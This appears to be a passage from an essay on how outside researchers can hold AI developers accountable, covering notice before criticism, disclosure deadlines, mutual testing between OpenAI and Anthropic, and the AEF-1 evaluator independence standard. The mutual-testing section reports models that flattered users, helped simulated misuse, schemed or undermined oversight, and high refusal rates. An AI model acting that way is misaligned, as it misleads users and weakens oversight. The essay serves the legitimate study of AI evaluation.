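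The case for giving a company notice is strongest when only the company can correct a claim. Someone who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests should ask first, because the developer may have run them without saying so, as xAI's adviser said the company had with Grok 4. Asking about a missing system card is much less useful, since anyone can check whether the company has published one. Expecting notice only for claims that the company alone can correct would catch many of the worst mistakes and leave most outside criticism unaffected.

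### Deadlines in computer security

Security researchers have developed the practice of coordinated disclosure over decades. A person who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details later, usually after the maker repairs it or a fixed period passes. The delay protects users, because criminals could exploit a flaw that is public but not yet repaired.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the technical details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the company, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details.

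The team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. By early 2022 the makers had fixed 351 (93 percent) and declined to fix 14. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Some of these repairs would have happened without a deadline, and other things may have made companies faster. But unlike the other arrangements, the deadline carries a penalty, because the team can publish without anyone's permission and a company that does nothing knows when that will happen.

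In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standard reports of flaws, and companies would accept them and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A shared channel would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The proposal followed an October 2024 workshop where speakers discussed what AI evaluation lacked. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) lists the reporting channels, legal protection and rewards that software researchers already had.

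The speakers disagreed about how similar the two fields are. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, thought finding a flaw in an AI system was much like finding one in software (Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024)). Rumman Chowdhury pointed out that AI systems behave probabilistically and that researchers often cannot identify what causes a harmful answer, which makes the problem hard to fix. Both may be right, since Ellis's point is mostly about finding flaws and Chowdhury's is about fixing them.

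Chowdhury's point makes it hard to tell whether a developer has met a deadline. Suppose a repaired model still gives a dangerous answer to 1 percent of attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and might report that the developer has fixed the problem. An attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. The tester and the developer would need to agree in advance on how many attempts to make and what failure rate counts as fixed.

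An overall verdict on a company is even harder to fit into this system. A deadline works because the company has a definite task, such as fixing a filter that fails when the request is in another language, and both sides can tell when it is finished. Calling a company reckless doesn't give it such a task. Keeping a flaw private for 90 days also protects users from attackers. Attackers can't exploit the opinion that a company is badly run, so withholding it only leaves users uninformed for longer.

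Some criticisms of a company do fit this kind of rule, though. A developer can publish a missing system card or release former staff from a secret clause within 90 days, and anyone affected can check whether it has. Critics could turn a verdict into a list of such tasks, send it to the company, and publish whatever the company had not done by the deadline. They would still have to leave out doubts about its motives and long-term plans.

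### Competitors who test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each company used its own tests and had the other's permission. This broke the competitor rule, but both companies had the same opportunity to publish embarrassing results about the other.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with misuse or undermine human oversight. It found that o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, attempts to get round their safeguards, factual accuracy and scheming. In the accuracy tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini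 declined far less often but made more things up.

Because each company can publish about the other, the exchange makes it harder for either to be unfair, but it could also make both lenient. The published results suggest that neither problem was severe. Each company reported faults in the other's models, and Anthropic's praise for o3 is hard to explain as an attempt to win customers. But nobody outside the two companies knows whether they left anything out.

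Only a company with its own model can make this kind of deal, because a professor has nothing comparable to offer. A developer that expects to do badly can decline. No outside body required OpenAI and Anthropic to publish, and none could make them repeat the exercise. The results also covered models already on sale and revealed little about how either company decides what to release, so the exercise is better evidence for competitors sharing findings than for their issuing verdicts.

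### Independence rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, instead sets conditions on who does the judging. Its standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, one of the four evaluators now working inside OpenAI, founded and chairs the Forum.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It also completes a checklist, which readers can compare with the report.

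The AI Evaluator Forum added to these conditions in September 2026, when developers were promising to let evaluators work inside their companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that developers should admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Developers may remove sensitive information only through a time-limited process. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and their funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering.

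More than 100 people signed the Forum's letter, including some who disagree about public verdicts. Chowdhury, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later signed the MisAnthropic Statement too, but Nathan Lambert, another signatory of the letter, found that statement too strong. People can evidently agree on the conditions for a credible evaluation while disagreeing about what researchers should say.

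These rules address thin evidence and commercial ties, and they allow a harsh conclusion. They also begin to define what counts as an examination, which the examination rule does not define. Some specialists in AI auditing have gone further and proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to catch deception. A researcher could then state which level a verdict was based on.

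#### Gaps in the standard

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not people who have just left, recently worked as consultants or are waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

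Bak-Coleman's strongest example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still correctly stated that nobody was also employed there at the time. He found this in the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR was more open than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the job discussions.

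Another gap is that the ban on control covers only the developer under evaluation. A rival could in principle control the evaluator, though it would have to disclose any shares it held. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. Members with ties to a competing product may discuss the recommendations it affects but may not vote on them.

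The Forum could close both gaps with a few extra questions. Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access would be harder to address, because an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has no contract or payment to disclose.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced links between the Forum's members, AI companies and wealthy donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. METR uses the same standard as Transluce but refuses such donations. Transluce's evaluation of OpenAI may be fair, but a reader would want to know that almost a third of Transluce's income came from employees of OpenAI's main competitor.

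#### Publication and enforcement

An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions but not to publish all the evidence for them. In its November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" in its conclusions, but he also said, "We redacted a lot," because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their work (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

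McCandlish's explanation is reasonable, because a list of what makes AI research faster would be useful to every competitor. But in a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redacted material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the part that matters most. The standard can give them grounds for that trust, but they still can't check the conclusion themselves.

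SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, says that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. It also promises to state whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These are good rules, but SecureBio gave Anthropic a veto over its review of the August risk report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the veto to hide a bad result, but it still shows that an evaluator with good principles may accept weaker terms when a developer controls access.

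Nobody outside the evaluators seems to be responsible for checking whether they follow AEF-1. The Forum's letter says that conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". In September 2026 six companies promised the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes that promise as voluntary and says evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules.

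A law could make such evaluations compulsory and punish evaluators who conceal a conflict of interest, but it would not automatically make the evaluations useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company that has passed a weak compulsory audit can cite it against all critics, including those who know more than the auditor did.

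### One claim, rewritten five ways

Suppose a researcher has tested the newest model from Northgate, a fictional developer. The model answered 20 of 50 requests for help with chemical weapons, and Northgate has published no system card. The researcher's first draft reads, "Northgate doesn't care about safety." The researcher would report the same facts differently under each arrangement.

- Published criteria: "On 1 March we checked nine developers for five safety practices. Northgate had one of them, and the other eight had four on average." The researcher now has to do nine times as much work, but readers can see whether Northgate is unusual.
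- Notice and reply: "Northgate's model answered 20 of our 50 requests for help with chemical weapons, and we think it was reckless to release it. Northgate saw this text a week ago and told us that a filter had failed." The verdict stays, and the reply gives readers another explanation to consider.
- A deadline: "On 1 March we reported a flaw in the safeguards of Northgate's model. We will publish the details on 30 May." If the flaw is still there on 30 May, the researcher can publish the test results. In the meantime, users know which product to be careful with.
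- Mutual testing: "Northgate's model answered 20 of our 50 requests. In Northgate's tests, our model answered 12 of 50." The researcher needs to work for a developer that is willing to publish the second sentence.
- Independence rules: "None of us has worked for Northgate or a competitor in the past four years, and neither has paid us. Northgate removed two technical details, which do not affect our conclusion that its safeguards were too weak for release." This version adds the four-year limit that Bak-Coleman finds missing from AEF-1.

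The notice and independence versions still include a harsh judgement of the release, while the other three leave readers to form their own. All five drop the claim about what Northgate cares about, because neither the 50 requests nor the missing card could have shown that.
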